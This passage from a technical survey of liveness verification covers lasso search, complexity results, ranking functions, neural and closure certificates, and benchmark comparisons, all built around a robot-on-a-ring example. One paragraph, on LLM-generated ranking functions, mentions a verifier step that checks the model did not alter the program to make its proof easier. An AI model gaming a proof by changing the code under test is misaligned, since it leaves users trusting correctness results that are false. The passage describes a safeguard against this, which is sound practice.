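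FAIR, published in 2011, searches for the loop directly. It uses a safety checker to find a reachable accepting pair and then to check whether that pair can reach itself again. If it can't, the checker returns an inductive invariant that contains everything reachable from the pair. A run that enters this set can never leave it, so every loop lies either entirely inside or entirely outside it. FAIR uses this to narrow its later searches and moves on to another accepting pair.

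Xia, Cimatti and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding the Shoals*, combined features of both methods in rlive. From one accepting pair, rlive searches for another, then repeats the search from there. If a pair comes up twice, rlive has found a lasso. If rlive can't reach another accepting pair, the checker's invariant is a set of pairs from which accepting visits can happen only finitely often, which the paper calls a shoal. No counterexample can pass through a shoal, so rlive excludes it from the rest of the search and backtracks.

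With the working robot, for example, rlive might go from (1, no more A) to (5, no more A). The next step brings the robot to A, which refutes the guess, and no accepting pair follows. The refuted pairs form a shoal. Since (5, no more A) leads only into the shoal, rlive discards it, then (4, no more A), and so on until no accepting pairs remain. With the faulty robot, rlive reaches (3, no more C) twice and reports the lasso.

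Xia and colleagues compared the methods on 223 problems from the 2015 and 2017 hardware model checking competitions, allowing an hour for each. The comparison included two implementations of FAIR.

| Method | Properties proved | Violations found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| rlive | 66 | 93 | 159 |
| k-liveness with a separate counterexample search | 61 | 85 | 146 |
| Liveness-to-safety translation | 65 | 74 | 139 |
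| k-liveness, checking its own failures for repeated states | 63 | 75 | 138 |
| k-FAIR, a combination of k-liveness and FAIR | 54 | 70 | 124 |
| FAIR in the tool IIMC | 47 | 35 | 82 |
| FAIR in the tool nuXmv | 29 | 37 | 66 |

Most of rlive's lead comes from finding violations, since it proved only one more property than the translation of 2002. Much of the lead also depends on a shortcut that discards pairs with no way forward. Without it, rlive solved 145 problems. FAIR is more useful than its total suggests, because rlive and IIMC's version of FAIR would together have solved 174 problems, more than any other two methods in the comparison.

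### Infinite systems can fail without a loop

Suppose the faulty robot also counts how many steps it has waited in cell 3. It can still wait forever, but each step now raises the counter, so the run never repeats a state. The system therefore violates GF C, but no lasso shows the violation. The liveness-to-safety translation finds no loop that misses C and would wrongly report that the system is correct, and FAIR has the same flaw. k-liveness never proves a false property, but it can fail on correct systems, such as the one whose gaps keep growing.

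*Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive* (Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, 2025) extends rlive to systems with infinitely many states. The method groups states by a finite list of yes-or-no conditions, such as "r > 0", and looks for a loop among the groups. Such a loop may not correspond to any real run, so the method checks each loop it finds.

- If the system can really follow the loop and return to the same state, the method reports a violation.
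- If the system cannot follow the loop even a certain finite number of times, the method adds conditions that separate the states more finely.
- If the system can follow it any finite number of times but not forever, the method looks for a quantity that falls on every passage and cannot fall forever.

The countdown in the growing-gap system is an example of the last case. The group "r > 0" leads back to itself, but r falls at every step and never goes below zero. Given this fact, the method can rule out the loop.

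With twenty minutes for each of 835 problems, the new method solved 613 and an earlier extension of the liveness-to-safety translation solved 591. Between them they solved 647. Cimatti and colleagues also describe where the method fails. It reports a violation only when it finds a real lasso, so it would run forever on the robot with the counter. It also fails to prove some true properties. In one of their examples, each pass through a loop lowers a number by one, raises it by one and lowers it by one again. The number falls overall, so the loop must end, but the method compares every pair of accepting states along the way, and the rise in the middle prevents the proof.

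For the robot with the counter, a different kind of counterexample works, called a recurrent set. *Termination Analysis of Linear-Constraint Programs* (2025) defines this as a non-empty set of states, each of which has at least one successor in the set. A program can run forever exactly when it can reach such a set. By the same reasoning, a system violates GF C exactly when it can reach a recurrent set in which no state satisfies C. For the robot, the states in which it is in cell 3, with any value of the counter, form such a set. *Recurrence Sets for Proving Fair Non-termination under Axiomatic Memory Consistency Models* (Haas, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to concurrent programs under fairness assumptions, though its implemented algorithm still looks for lassos.

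### What no search can settle

For programs with unlimited memory, no algorithm answers all these questions, but some questions are harder than others. The table covers programs with finitely many choices at each step.

| Question | Class | Can a search always confirm a "yes"? | Can a search always confirm a "no"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the program reach an unsafe state? | Σ⁰₁ | yes | no |
| Does every run stop? | Σ⁰₁ | yes | no |
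| Does every run visit C infinitely often? | Π⁰₂ | no | no |
| Does every fair run visit C infinitely often? | Π¹₁ | no | no |

A search can try longer and longer runs until it finds an unsafe state, if one is reachable. It can also confirm that a program always stops, because the tree of all the program's runs is finite if every run stops and each step has finitely many choices. It cannot always confirm that no unsafe state is reachable or that some run never stops. *Deciding Hyperproperties Combined with Functional Specifications* (2022) gives the corresponding result for programs with just two unlimited counters. Deciding whether such a program has a run that halts is complete for the class of problems where a search can confirm a "yes", meaning it is among the hardest in that class.

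Recurrence has the form "for every i there is a j", followed by a condition a computer can check. Problems of this form make up the class Π⁰₂. One of the hardest is whether a program halts on every input, which *Complexity of Fractran and Productivity* (2009) proves to be Π⁰₂-complete even for Fractran, a tiny programming language by the mathematician John Conway. This problem reduces to recurrence. For any program, we can build a robot that runs it on input 0, visits C when the program halts, then does the same for input 1, and so on. The robot visits C infinitely often exactly when the program halts on every input.

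Termination is a special case of recurrence. *SV-LIB 1.0*, a 2025 format for exchanging verification tasks, notes that termination can be expressed by having a finished program repeat an exit step forever and requiring the program to visit that step infinitely often. Termination is easier than general recurrence because one visit to the exit step guarantees all the later ones.

Fairness makes recurrence much harder. *The aperiodic Domino problem in higher dimension* (2022) cites David Harel's theorem that it is Σ¹₁-complete to decide whether a nondeterministic Turing machine has a run that visits a given state infinitely often. The opposite question, whether every run visits the state only finitely often, is therefore Π¹₁-complete, as *Restricted Chase Termination* (2025) also proves. Both classes contain every problem that can be stated with any number of "for every" and "there is" quantifiers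 over whole numbers.

For a robot that never visits C, the requirement GF open → GF C holds exactly when the door opens only finitely often on every run, so checking it is at least as hard as Harel's problem. Fair termination is equally hard. *Context-Bounded Verification of Liveness Properties for Multithreaded Shared-Memory Programs* (2020) reports that it is Π¹₁-complete even for a fixed number of recursive threads that share a finite memory. Termination becomes decidable if the scheduler may interrupt each thread only a fixed number of times.

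*Algorithmic metatheorems for decidable LTL model checking over infinite systems* (2009) studies systems whose states are words and whose steps a finite automaton can recognise. Checking LTL requirements on these systems is Π¹₁-complete in general. It is much easier if no step changes the length of the word, because each run then has only finitely many words available and a violation can again take the form of a lasso.

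These results also limit what certificates can do. If exactly the programs that satisfy recurrence had certificates that a computer could check, a search through all possible certificates would confirm every correct program. This is impossible for a Π⁰₂-complete problem, so any sound method of this kind must miss some correct programs. The same argument applies to counterexamples. Every violation has a recurrent set that avoids C, but some of these sets have no description that a computer could check.

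## Ranking functions that measure progress to the next visit

When the working robot leaves A, it is five steps away from its next visit, and every step brings it one step closer. It cannot keep getting closer forever, so it must reach A again. A ranking function generalises this argument. It gives each state a value that must decrease on every step from a state outside the goal and cannot decrease forever. Checking this doesn't require searching for loops, so the method also works for systems with infinitely many states.

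### Why a falling value forces a visit

An order is well-founded if it has no infinite descending sequence, so a value in such an order can't fall forever. The whole numbers 0, 1, 2, … are well-founded. A sequence that starts at 5, for example, can fall at most five times. The real numbers, even the positive ones, are not well-founded, because 1, 1/2, 1/4, … falls forever. A robot that starts one metre from C and halves the remaining distance at each step therefore gets closer at every step without ever reaching C.

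Requiring a minimum fall solves this. If a value starts at v, never goes below 0 and falls by at least η > 0 at each step, it can fall at most v/η times. Suppose the halving robot counts as being at C once it is within one centimetre. Until then each step covers more than half a centimetre, so it arrives after at most 200 steps. (It really needs seven, because the early steps are much longer than the minimum.)

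The lower bound matters just as much. The negative of the number of steps taken so far decreases by one at every step of every system, so a function that decreases without a lower bound doesn't prove that the agent will reach its next visit.

### The conditions

Chatterjee, Goharshady and colleagues (2024), in *Sound and Complete Witnesses for Template-based Verification of LTL Properties*, give conditions under which a real-valued function f on states proves recurrence. They call it a universal Büchi ranking function:

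- f(s) ≥ 0 for every initial state s.
- If f(s) ≥ 0 and s is outside the goal set, then 0 ≤ f(s′) ≤ f(s) − 1 for every state s′ that one step from s can lead to.
- If f(s) ≥ 0 and s is in the goal set, then f(s′) ≥ 0 for every such s′.

The states with f(s) ≥ 0 form an inductive invariant. (Barrier certificates use the opposite sign.) Outside the goal, f must also fall by at least 1, but at the goal it may rise by any amount. Oumer and colleagues replace 1 with any fixed η > 0, which is equivalent because f can be divided by η.

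To prove that these conditions imply recurrence, take any run. Its first state has a value of at least 0, and so does every later state, by the other two conditions. Suppose the run visits the goal only finitely often, and let v be the value of a state after the last visit. Each step from there on lowers the value by at least 1, so after n steps the value is at most v − n. This is negative when n is greater than v, which contradicts the lower bound of 0.

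The proof also gives a time limit, since from a state with value v the next visit comes within v steps.

### The ranks on the ring

For sub-goal A, the rank of a cell is the number of clockwise steps from it to cell 0.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank for A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Rank after the working robot's next step | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Each step out of cells 1 through 5 lowers the rank by one. The step out of cell 0 raises it from 0 to 5, which the third condition allows because cell 0 is the goal.

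The faulty robot's wait in cell 3 breaks the second condition, which would require f(3) ≤ f(3) − 1. Giving cell 3 a negative value doesn't avoid this, because the robot can reach cell 3 from cell 0 and the conditions keep the value at or above 0 at every step. So the faulty robot has no Büchi ranking function for A.

Two more functions are enough for the whole patrol, one for B with values 2, 1, 0, 5, 4, 3 and one for C with values 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 5.

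A ranking function still exists if the state limits how often the agent can wait. Suppose the fault allows at most three waits per round, and the state records the number of waits left, w, which resets to 3 when the agent leaves cell 0. The distance to A plus w is then a valid rank, because each move lowers the distance by one and each wait lowers w by one.

A rank can also measure progress in a system that makes arbitrary choices. *Implicit Rankings for Verifying Liveness Properties in First-Order Logic* (Lotan and Shoham, 2024) describes a ring of n machines, numbered 0 to n − 1, some of which hold a privilege. At each step, a scheduler picks any machine with a privilege, and that machine passes it to its right-hand neighbour. If the neighbour already has one, the two merge. To prove that the scheduler eventually picks machine 0, let the rank be the sum of n − i over every machine i other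 than 0 that holds a privilege. With six machines and privileges at 2 and 5, the rank is 4 + 1 = 5. If the scheduler picks machine 2, its privilege moves to machine 3 and the rank falls to 3 + 1 = 4. Picking any machine other than 0 lowers the rank, so the scheduler must eventually pick machine 0. The rank may rise on that step, but the same argument then applies again, so the scheduler picks machine 0 infinitely often.

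This one argument covers rings of every size. It is hard to automate because first-order logic cannot directly express a sum with an unlimited number of terms. Lotan and Shoham therefore give a solver formulas that relate two successive states and imply that the rank has fallen, so they never have to write down the rank itself.

### A rank with no upper limit

The countdown to the next visit is already a valid rank for the system whose gaps between visits keep growing, even though that system violates every fixed deadline. V(k, r) = r starts at 1, falls by one on every step from outside the goal, and rises only on the step after a visit, to k + 1.

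V is unbounded, and so is every other ranking function for this system. If a ranking function never exceeded M, the next visit would always come within M steps, so the system would satisfy bounded return with T = M + 1, but it does not satisfy bounded return for any T.

Researchers usually search for polynomial ranking functions. Oumer and colleagues assume that the set of states is compact, which for positions and speeds means that it is bounded and includes its edges. Every polynomial is bounded on such a set, so finding a polynomial rank proves bounded return and not only recurrence. If the gaps between visits in such a system have no bound, no polynomial of any degree can serve as a rank.

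### When a single number is not enough

Chatterjee and colleagues also prove the converse, that a ranking function exists whenever every run visits the goal infinitely often. Their function is 0 at reachable goal states and −1 at unreachable states. At every other state it is the largest number of steps that the next visit can take. The theorem needs their assumption that each step has only finitely many possible outcomes, because otherwise there may be no largest number.

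A robot might pick a whole number N as it enters cell 3, wait there for N steps, and then move to C. It would always reach C, but the rank of cell 2 would have to be greater than every possible N, so no number would be large enough. This would not be a problem if the robot picked N at C, where the rank may rise.

Since a single number fails, the rank can be the pair (distance to C, waits left). Pairs are compared by their first numbers, and by their second numbers only if the first are equal. Cell 2 has the rank (2, 0). Entering cell 3 gives (1, N), which is lower however large N is. Each wait then lowers the second number by one until the rank is (1, 0), and the next step reaches C with (0, 0). This order, called lexicographic, is well-founded because the first number can fall only finitely often, and between two of its falls the second can fall only finitely often too.

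The same idea handles fairness assumptions. If we assume that the faulty robot never waits forever, then each time it enters cell 3 it will wait a finite number of times, though the state doesn't include this number. *Verifying First-Order Temporal Properties of Infinite-State Systems via Timers and Rankings* (2026) adds such numbers to the state as timers. Each timer gives the number of steps until some formula next holds, and counts down with each step. The timers then encode the fairness assumption, so the rest is an ordinary proof with a falling rank.

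The main example in that work is a protocol in which threads take numbered tickets and enter a critical section one at a time. The proof assumes that one thread waits forever and derives a rank that would have to fall forever. The rank has four components, compared in this order:

1. the number of steps until the thread is shut out for good;
2. the difference between its ticket and the one now being served;
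3. whether any thread is in the critical section;
4. the number of steps until the scheduler next runs the thread whose turn it is.

The user must supply the rank and any supporting invariants. A solver then checks that every step lowers the rank. Certificates over pairs of states combine several functions more loosely, allowing them to decrease independently.

### One rank for the whole round

A single ranking function on the product of the ring and the patrol automaton can prove that rounds never stop. It consists of one function per automaton state, each taking the cell as input.

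| Automaton state | Rank | Values on the working robot's run |
|---|---|---|
| a: A is due | steps to the next visit to A, plus 4 | 5 in cell 5 |
| b: B is due | steps to the next visit to B, plus 2 | 4 in cell 0, 3 in cell 1 |
| c: C is due | steps to the next visit to C | 2 in cell 2, 1 in cell 3 |
| d: round complete | 0 | 0 in cell 4 |

From the start, the ranks along the run are 4, 3, 2, 1, 0, 5, 4 and so on. The rank rises only at the end of a round. The added constants are needed because reaching B does not complete a round. Without them, the rank would go from 1 in cell 1 to 2 in cell 2, a rise outside the goal.

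A product rank takes more work than three separate ranks and proves nothing extra for the plain patrol, but it is useful when the requirement also fixes the order of visits. With the strict-order automaton, we can keep the ranks of the six reachable pairs and give every other pair −1. The invariant part proves that the robot never visits a sub-goal too early, and the falling part proves that it keeps completing rounds.

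### Chaining proofs, and how a chain breaks

Another way to prove the round is to prove separately that the robot gets from A to B, from B to C, and from C to A. Each leg needs a rank that falls until the robot arrives. The rank need not meet any condition after arrival, because the next leg's proof covers what follows.

The legs have to fit together. Suppose cell 2 has an inner and an outer lane, both of which count as B, and the robot may enter either from cell 1. The inner lane leads on to cell 3, but the outer lane is a dead end where the robot stays forever. Someone might prove the following:

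- From A, every run reaches B, with ranks 2, 1, 0.
- From the inner lane of B, every run reaches C, with ranks 2, 1, 0.
- From C, every run reaches A, with ranks 2, 1, 0.

All three proofs are correct, but the robot can go from A to the outer lane and never reach C. The first proof guarantees only that the robot reaches some point in cell 2, but the second applies only if it starts in the inner lane.

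A sound chain has a set of entry states for each sub-goal: E_A, E_B and E_C. Every initial state is in E_A. Every run from E_A reaches E_B, every run from E_B reaches E_C, and every run from E_C reaches E_A. In the example, E_B must contain only the inner lane, because no run from the outer lane reaches C. The step from E_A to E_B then correctly fails until someone changes the controller to always take the inner lane.

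The mistake is easier to make when the labels omit the relevant part of the state. For example, a robot may enter B in the right place but with only enough charge for one more step, when C is two steps away.

### A trained controller for docking a spacecraft

Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, built a chain of this kind for neural networks that dock one spacecraft with another. This is the docking task on which the same group had also tried k-induction. A second neural network serves as the certificate V. Its conditions use two thresholds, α > β, and a minimum fall ε > 0:

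- V(x) ≤ β for every initial state x.
- V(x) ≥ α for every unsafe state x.
- If x is outside the goal and V(x) ≤ β, the next step lowers V by at least ε.

If V also has a lower bound, the craft reaches the goal without entering an unsafe state. Mandal and colleagues point out that a network whose output is a floating-point number always has such a bound. The resulting limit on the number of steps can be loose, though. They set β to 1 and ε to 10⁻⁷, so even if V never went below −10, the certificate would only guarantee arrival within about 110 million steps. In simulations, most of the controllers they tried docked in 50 to 60 steps on average.

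The certificate proves that the agent reaches the goal once, which is enough for docking. Proving that it returns infinitely often would also require that a step from a goal state with V(x) ≤ β lead to a state where V is at most β.

They trained the controller and certificate together until neither violated a condition on the sampled states, then used the neural network verifier Marabou to search for violations elsewhere. They added training points near each violation it found. With a 12-hour limit, the plain version of this method succeeded in one of 25 attempts. Fixing the certificate's value by hand in the goal and unsafe regions helped because the network then had less to learn. Even so, single certificates worked only for starting positions within 3 metres of the target along each axis, and at that range two of five attempts succeeded.

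The chain went further, covering starting positions within 11 metres in five stages. The first controller and certificate cover a small region around the target. The goal of the second pair is to bring the craft into the region where the first certificate guarantees arrival, and each later pair extends the coverage outwards in the same way. This rules out the fault in the two-lane example, because each stage ends only where the next proof applies. The whole chain took 5.7 hours, counting only the fastest attempt at each stage.

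In *Verifying Omega-Regular Properties of Neural Network-Controlled Systems via Proof Certificates*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) verify requirements on infinite runs of such controllers, but their certificates are defined over pairs of states.

### A rank that counts down the violations

A Büchi ranking function on the product needs a deterministic automaton for the requirement, and some requirements have none. Giacobbe and colleagues therefore use the violation automaton and prove that its accepting visits must stop, with an invariant I and a rank V whose values come from a well-founded set:

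- I contains every initial pair, and no step leaves it.
- V never rises on a step from a pair in I.
- V falls on every step from an accepting pair in I.

The rank must never rise here, because if it rose once between falls in every round, the accepting visits could go on forever. It may stay the same for any number of steps at pairs that are not accepting.

For the requirement GF C on the working ring, the rank is 5 until the automaton guesses that the robot will never visit C again. After the guess, the rank is the robot's distance to C, which is at most 5 and falls at every step. When the robot reaches C and refutes the guess, the rank is 0 and stays 0. For the faulty robot, the rank would have to fall while the robot waits in cell 3 under this guess, which is impossible.

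This use of a rank is harder than the first on the system with growing gaps. A guess made just after the k-th visit lasts for k + 1 steps, so the rank under that guess must start at k + 1 or more. Since the rank while watching can never rise, it would have to be at least k + 1 for every later k, which is impossible for any single number. A pair works again, with (1, 0) while watching and (0, r) after the guess.

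Giacobbe and colleagues illustrate the role of the invariant with a hardware counter c that starts at 0, rises by one at each clock tick and returns to 0 after 63. The signal a is on while c is below 60, and b is on only when c is 60. The requirement is a U b, and the violation automaton has three states:

- In q0 it is waiting for b. This state is accepting, because waiting forever is a violation.
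- It moves to q1 when b comes on. This state is not accepting, and the automaton never leaves it.
- It moves to q2 if a goes off before b has come on. This state is accepting, and the automaton never leaves it either.

The automaton reads the signals as the counter leaves each value. In q0 the rank is 61 − c, so it starts at 61 and falls by one per tick to 1 at c = 60. There the automaton reads b and moves to q1, where the rank stays at 0.

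No rank is possible for the pairs with q2. The counter cycles through its 64 values, and since q2 is accepting, the rank would have to fall at every tick and yet return to its old value when the cycle restarts. The real circuit never reaches q2, so the invariant leaves out these pairs. It also leaves out the pairs in which the automaton is in q0 and c is 61, 62 or 63, since those lead to q2.

### Learning the rank and the invariant

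The first version of the method, in *Neural Model Checking* (Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues, 2024), had no invariant. It trained only a rank, which had to meet the conditions on every pair, reachable or not. It could prove GF C for the working robot because the ranks above are valid on all pairs. It could not prove the requirement on the counter, or that the robot visits its sub-goals in strict order, because in both cases some unreachable pairs lie on accepting loops. For the same reason, it could not prove safety properties.

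The 2025 version uses one network for both the invariant and the rank. A pair belongs to the invariant if the network's output for it is at most a threshold κ, and that output is then the pair's rank. The procedure alternates between two programs.

1. A solver looks for whole-number network weights and a κ that satisfy the conditions on every example collected so far. At the start there are no examples.
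2. A second solver looks for any initial state or single step of the system that violates the conditions. If there is none, the proof is complete.
3. Otherwise the violations become new examples, and the first solver tries again. If no suitable weights exist, the procedure enlarges the network.

The proof depends only on the second solver's exhaustive check, so a badly trained network can waste time but cannot produce a false result.

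The procedure begins with a linear function for each automaton state, but this is not always enough. In the counter example, a linear function of c that decreases from c = 0 to c = 60 is lower still at c = 61, so it cannot exceed κ there, as it must to exclude 61 from the invariant. Adding a term that becomes active when c exceeds 60 solves this. In the experiments, linear functions alone completed 48 per cent of the tasks, and the full procedure completed 87 per cent.

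The tasks were 634 requirements on different sizes of eleven hardware designs. One design drives two displays, and its liveness requirements include a patrol with two sub-goals, in which each display must light up infinitely often if the reset signal eventually stays off. Every tool had five hours per task.

| Tool | Safety (206 tasks) | Liveness (219) | Both combined (209) | Total (634) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
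| Neural rank and invariant, 2025 | 190 | 192 | 172 | 554 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 | 540 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 | 435 |
| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 | 380 |
| Neural rank only, 2024 | – | 172 | – | 172 |

The 2025 method solved slightly more tasks than nuXmv, but its larger gain is in speed. It was faster than the fastest of the other tools on 66 per cent of the liveness tasks and 61 per cent of the combined ones, and it was at least 10,000 times faster on 27 per cent of the combined tasks.

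The neural method solved fewer pure safety tasks than ABC and nuXmv, which both solved all 206, and fewer than rIC3. The 16 tasks that the neural method missed all came from one design, which generates timing signals for a data bus. Most safety tasks were easy, and on 80 per cent of them both the neural method and its best rival finished within a second. The neural method also solved none of the 16 liveness tasks on a load–store circuit, though the 2024 version had solved 15.

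Many of these failures may come from the solver that chose the weights rather than from a limit of the certificates. The solver often crashed or made rounding errors, and only two tasks ran out of time. Switching to another solver, Z3, raised the completion rate from 87 to 96 per cent, though Z3 was about seven times slower on the tasks it solved. Giacobbe and colleagues describe the designs as textbook-level and leave open how well the method would work on industrial ones.

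Language models can also propose ranking functions. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) had a model add a ranking function to a C program, written as assertions that the value falls and has a lower limit. A verifier checked the assertions and reported any failure back to the model. It also checked that the model had not altered the program itself to make the proof easier. The method proved termination for 333 of 358 programs, 22 more than the winner of the termination category in a 2026 verification competition. Because these programs stop, their ranks never have to rise again after a visit.

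### What is complete for polynomial programs

For programs whose assignments and tests use only polynomials, Chatterjee and colleagues search for a ranking function algebraically instead of guessing one. Their algorithm fixes a degree and assigns a polynomial with unknown coefficients to each combination of program location and automaton state. Each condition on the rank requires one polynomial to be non-negative wherever certain others are. The algorithm looks for an identity that proves this. For example, x² + 2x is non-negative whenever x is, because it is a square plus a positive multiple of x. Matching the coefficients on both sides of such an identity gives quadratic equations and inequalities, which a solver tries to satisfy.

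The method is provably semi-complete, meaning that if a polynomial ranking function exists and the chosen degree is large enough, the quadratic system has a solution. For a fixed degree, solving the system takes less than exponential time in theory. If the solver finds no solution, the method returns "unknown".

A correct program may also have no polynomial rank. Suppose that in round k a program sets y to 1, doubles it k times, counts it down to 0 and then visits its goal. Every run visits the goal infinitely often. A rank must be at least the number of steps left before the next visit, so at the start of round k it must be at least 2ᵏ. Every polynomial in the program's variables is smaller than 2ᵏ at that point once k is large enough.

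The same approach can prove that a program is faulty. The rank then has to be non-negative in only one initial state, and only one of the possible next steps has to meet the conditions. Applied to the violation automaton, such a rank proves that a violating run exists, even if that run never repeats a state. For example, a search for lassos would miss the faulty robot that counts its waits, but a rank can prove the fault. The rank is 3, 2 and 1 for the pairs with cells 0, 1 and 2 while the automaton is watching, 0 for cell 3 once the automaton has guessed "no more C", and −1 for all other pairs. The rank does not depend on the wait counter, so the counter can rise without limit.

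In tests on the requirement that a variable x be non-negative infinitely often, the method settled 274 of 287 programs with linear arithmetic, proving 87 correct and 187 faulty. The established tool Ultimate LTLAutomizer settled 280, but it does not handle non-linear arithmetic. On 31 non-linear programs, the method and nuXmv each settled 26, of which the method proved 20 correct and nuXmv 17. Without the algebraic step, when the researchers gave the original conditions directly to Z3, it settled only 115 of the linear programs and none of the non-linear ones.

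## Certificates over pairs of states

A ranking function has to register progress on every step outside the goal. It is often easier to find several measures, each of which falls on some of the steps. Lecture slides from the University of Freiburg give a small example. A loop runs as long as the whole numbers x and y are both positive, and each time round it makes one of two moves:

- The first move replaces (x, y) with (x − 1, x).
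- The second move replaces (x, y) with (y − 2, x + 1).

The loop always ends, but the following argument doesn't prove it. The first move lowers x and the second lowers x + y, so every step lowers one of two quantities, neither of which can fall forever while the loop runs.

For example, suppose a robot shuttles between cells 2 and 3 of the ring. When it moves from 2 to 3, its clockwise distance to C falls from 2 to 1. When it moves back, its anticlockwise distance to A falls from 3 to 2. Each step lowers one of the two distances, and neither can go below zero, yet the robot never reaches A or C because each step also raises the distance that the previous step lowered.

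### Covering every pair, not only every step

Podelski and Rybalchenko proved in *Transition Invariants* (2004) that several rankings are enough if, for any two states of a run, at least one ranking falls from the earlier state to the later one. The shuttling robot fails this test because two steps take it from cell 2 back to cell 2, and no ranking can fall from a state to itself.

Their theorem is that a program always stops if and only if it has a disjunctively well-founded transition invariant. A transition invariant is a set of pairs of states that contains (s, t) whenever the program can reach s and then get from s to t in one or more steps. It may also contain other pairs. A relation is disjunctively well-founded if it is a union of finitely many well-founded relations. For example, if x and y are positive whole numbers, the relation "x has fallen or y has fallen" is a union of two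 well-founded relations.

One direction is easy, because if the program always stops, the set of all its reachable pairs is well-founded. The other direction uses Ramsey's theorem. If we colour every pair of whole numbers using finitely many colours, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour.

Suppose a program has such a transition invariant but also an infinite run s₀, s₁, s₂, …. For every i < j, at least one ranking falls from sᵢ to sⱼ, so we colour the pair (i, j) with one that does. Ramsey's theorem gives an infinite set of times whose pairs all have the same colour. The corresponding ranking falls from each of these times to the next, forever, which is impossible. These times may be far apart, so knowing only that some ranking falls on each single step would not be enough.

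The number of rankings must be finite. Suppose a counter rises by one forever. For each value i, the relation "the counter was i and is now higher" is well-founded, since it cannot apply twice in a row. Together, these infinitely many relations cover every pair of an earlier and a later state, but the counter never stops.

For the loop with x and y, the two original measures don't cover every pair. From (1, 10), the second move leads to (8, 2) and the first then leads to (7, 8). Over the two steps, x has risen from 1 to 7 and x + y from 11 to 15. However, y has fallen from 10 to 8, and adding y as a third measure completes the proof. If (x, y) is an earlier state and (x′, y′) a later one, at least one of four relations always holds:

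| Relation | What has fallen | After another first move | After another second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| P: x′ ≤ x − 1 and y′ ≤ x | x | P | P |
| Q: x′ ≤ y − 2 and y′ ≤ x + 1 | x + y | R | S |
| R: x′ ≤ y − 2 and y′ ≤ y − 1 | y | R | R |
| S: x′ ≤ x − 1 and y′ ≤ y − 1 | x and y | P | Q |

Taking the first move once gives P and taking the second move once gives Q, so the table covers runs of any length. The pair (max(x, y − 1), x + y), ordered lexicographically, also works as a single ranking, but it is harder to guess than x, y and x + y.

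The same method works for recurrence when we run the system alongside the violation automaton. The ranking then only has to fall between accepting states, and Podelski and Rybalchenko proved that such a proof exists whenever the requirement holds. The proof can use several rankings, and the others may rise while one falls, whereas the single violation rank of the previous section could never rise.

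Software verifiers can also use transition invariants to output their arguments in a form that another program can validate, which is useful because a verifier may have bugs. *Transition Invariants Revisited* (2026) does this for termination arguments, which the available formats had not supported.

### Closure certificates

For systems with real-valued states, the set of pairs has to come from a formula. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, use a bounded function T(x, y) that is at least 0 whenever the system can get from x to y. To prove that runs visit a set V only finitely often, T must satisfy three conditions for some fixed ξ > 0:

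- T(x, x′) ≥ 0 for every step from x to x′.
- If x can step to x′ and T(x′, y) ≥ 0, then T(x, y) ≥ 0.
- If x₀ is an initial state, v and w are in V, and T(x₀, v) and T(v, w) are both at least 0, then T(x₀, w) ≤ T(x₀, v) − ξ.

The first condition covers single steps. The second extends coverage backwards along a run, so by induction T covers every pair in which the second state is reachable from the first. The third requires T to fall between visits to V. Suppose a run starts at x₀ and later visits V at v₁, v₂, v₃, .... T covers all the pairs (x₀, vᵢ) and (vᵢ, vᵢ₊₁), so T(x₀, vᵢ) falls by at least ξ from each visit to the next and never goes below 0. If T never exceeds M, the run makes at most M/ξ + 1 visits after its start.

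To verify an LTL requirement, we take V to be the accepting pairs of the product with the violation automaton. For GF C and the working robot, we define T(x, y) as −1 if y is not reachable from x. If y is reachable, T(x, y) is the robot's distance to C when the automaton has guessed "no more C" in y, and 0 when it has not. This distance falls at every step until a visit to C refutes the guess, so the third condition holds with ξ = 1. The faulty robot has no closure certificate, because T(x₀, v) cannot fall while the robot waits in cell 3.

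Like the co-Büchi barrier certificates, a bounded closure certificate implies a common limit on the number of accepting visits, but nobody has to choose the limit in advance.

Closure certificates can also prove safety, and the paper argues that they may have a simpler form than barrier certificates. In its example, a system starts at 1, 3 or 5, always steps to 0, and must never be at 2 or 4. A barrier certificate must be at most 0 at 1, 3 and 5 and positive at 2 and 4, so it cannot be quadratic, but the closure certificate T(x, y) = −y is linear. The closure certificate is simpler only because pairs do not include a run's starting state unless the run returns there. A barrier certificate applied only after the first step could use the equally simple B(x) = x.

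The paper's first experiment has a similar weakness. It uses the linear certificate T(x, y) = 10 − 4.094y to prove that an oscillator's phase avoids an interval starting at about 2.44, and reports that the search for a linear barrier certificate failed. But the initial phases are below 1.8 and every step of the model leads to a phase below 2.2, so the linear function B(x) = x − 2.4 meets the standard conditions for a barrier certificate. The search probably used the stricter condition that B may never increase.

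In a harder experiment, a certificate proved that two connected rooms, both starting between 21 and 24 degrees, are at 26 degrees or below only finitely often. Finding the certificate took about an hour and a half.

### Learning a certificate from samples

These searches require a formula for the system. *Neural Closure Certificates* (Nadali, Murali and colleagues, 2024) requires only the system's next state at chosen sample points and a limit on how abruptly the system can change. It divides the range of states into cells of width ε and trains a neural network T on the centres of the cells. Training must satisfy each condition with a margin of η.

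The margin η extends the result from the samples to all states. Suppose the expressions in the conditions have Lipschitz constant L, so moving the states by a distance d changes each expression by at most Ld. Every state is within ε/2 of a sample, so each expression is at least η − Lε/2. If Lε/2 ≤ η, the conditions hold everywhere and the network is a valid closure certificate.

In the three case studies, a network with 80 hidden neurons proved that the system never enters one region and enters another only finitely often:

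| System | Cell width ε | Estimated L | Lε/2 | Margin η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One oscillator | 0.02 | 0.2798 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Temperatures of two rooms | 0.5 | 0.6814 | 0.170 | 0.2 |
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 0.05 | 1.002 | 0.025 | 0.2 |

Training took about five hours for the oscillator and four for the rooms. The proofs depend on the values of L, which Nadali and colleagues estimated. For the rooms, the proof would fail if the true value were more than 17 per cent above the estimate. The safety half of the rooms case is also trivial, since the forbidden region runs from 21 to 23 degrees while the model covers only 9 to 19.

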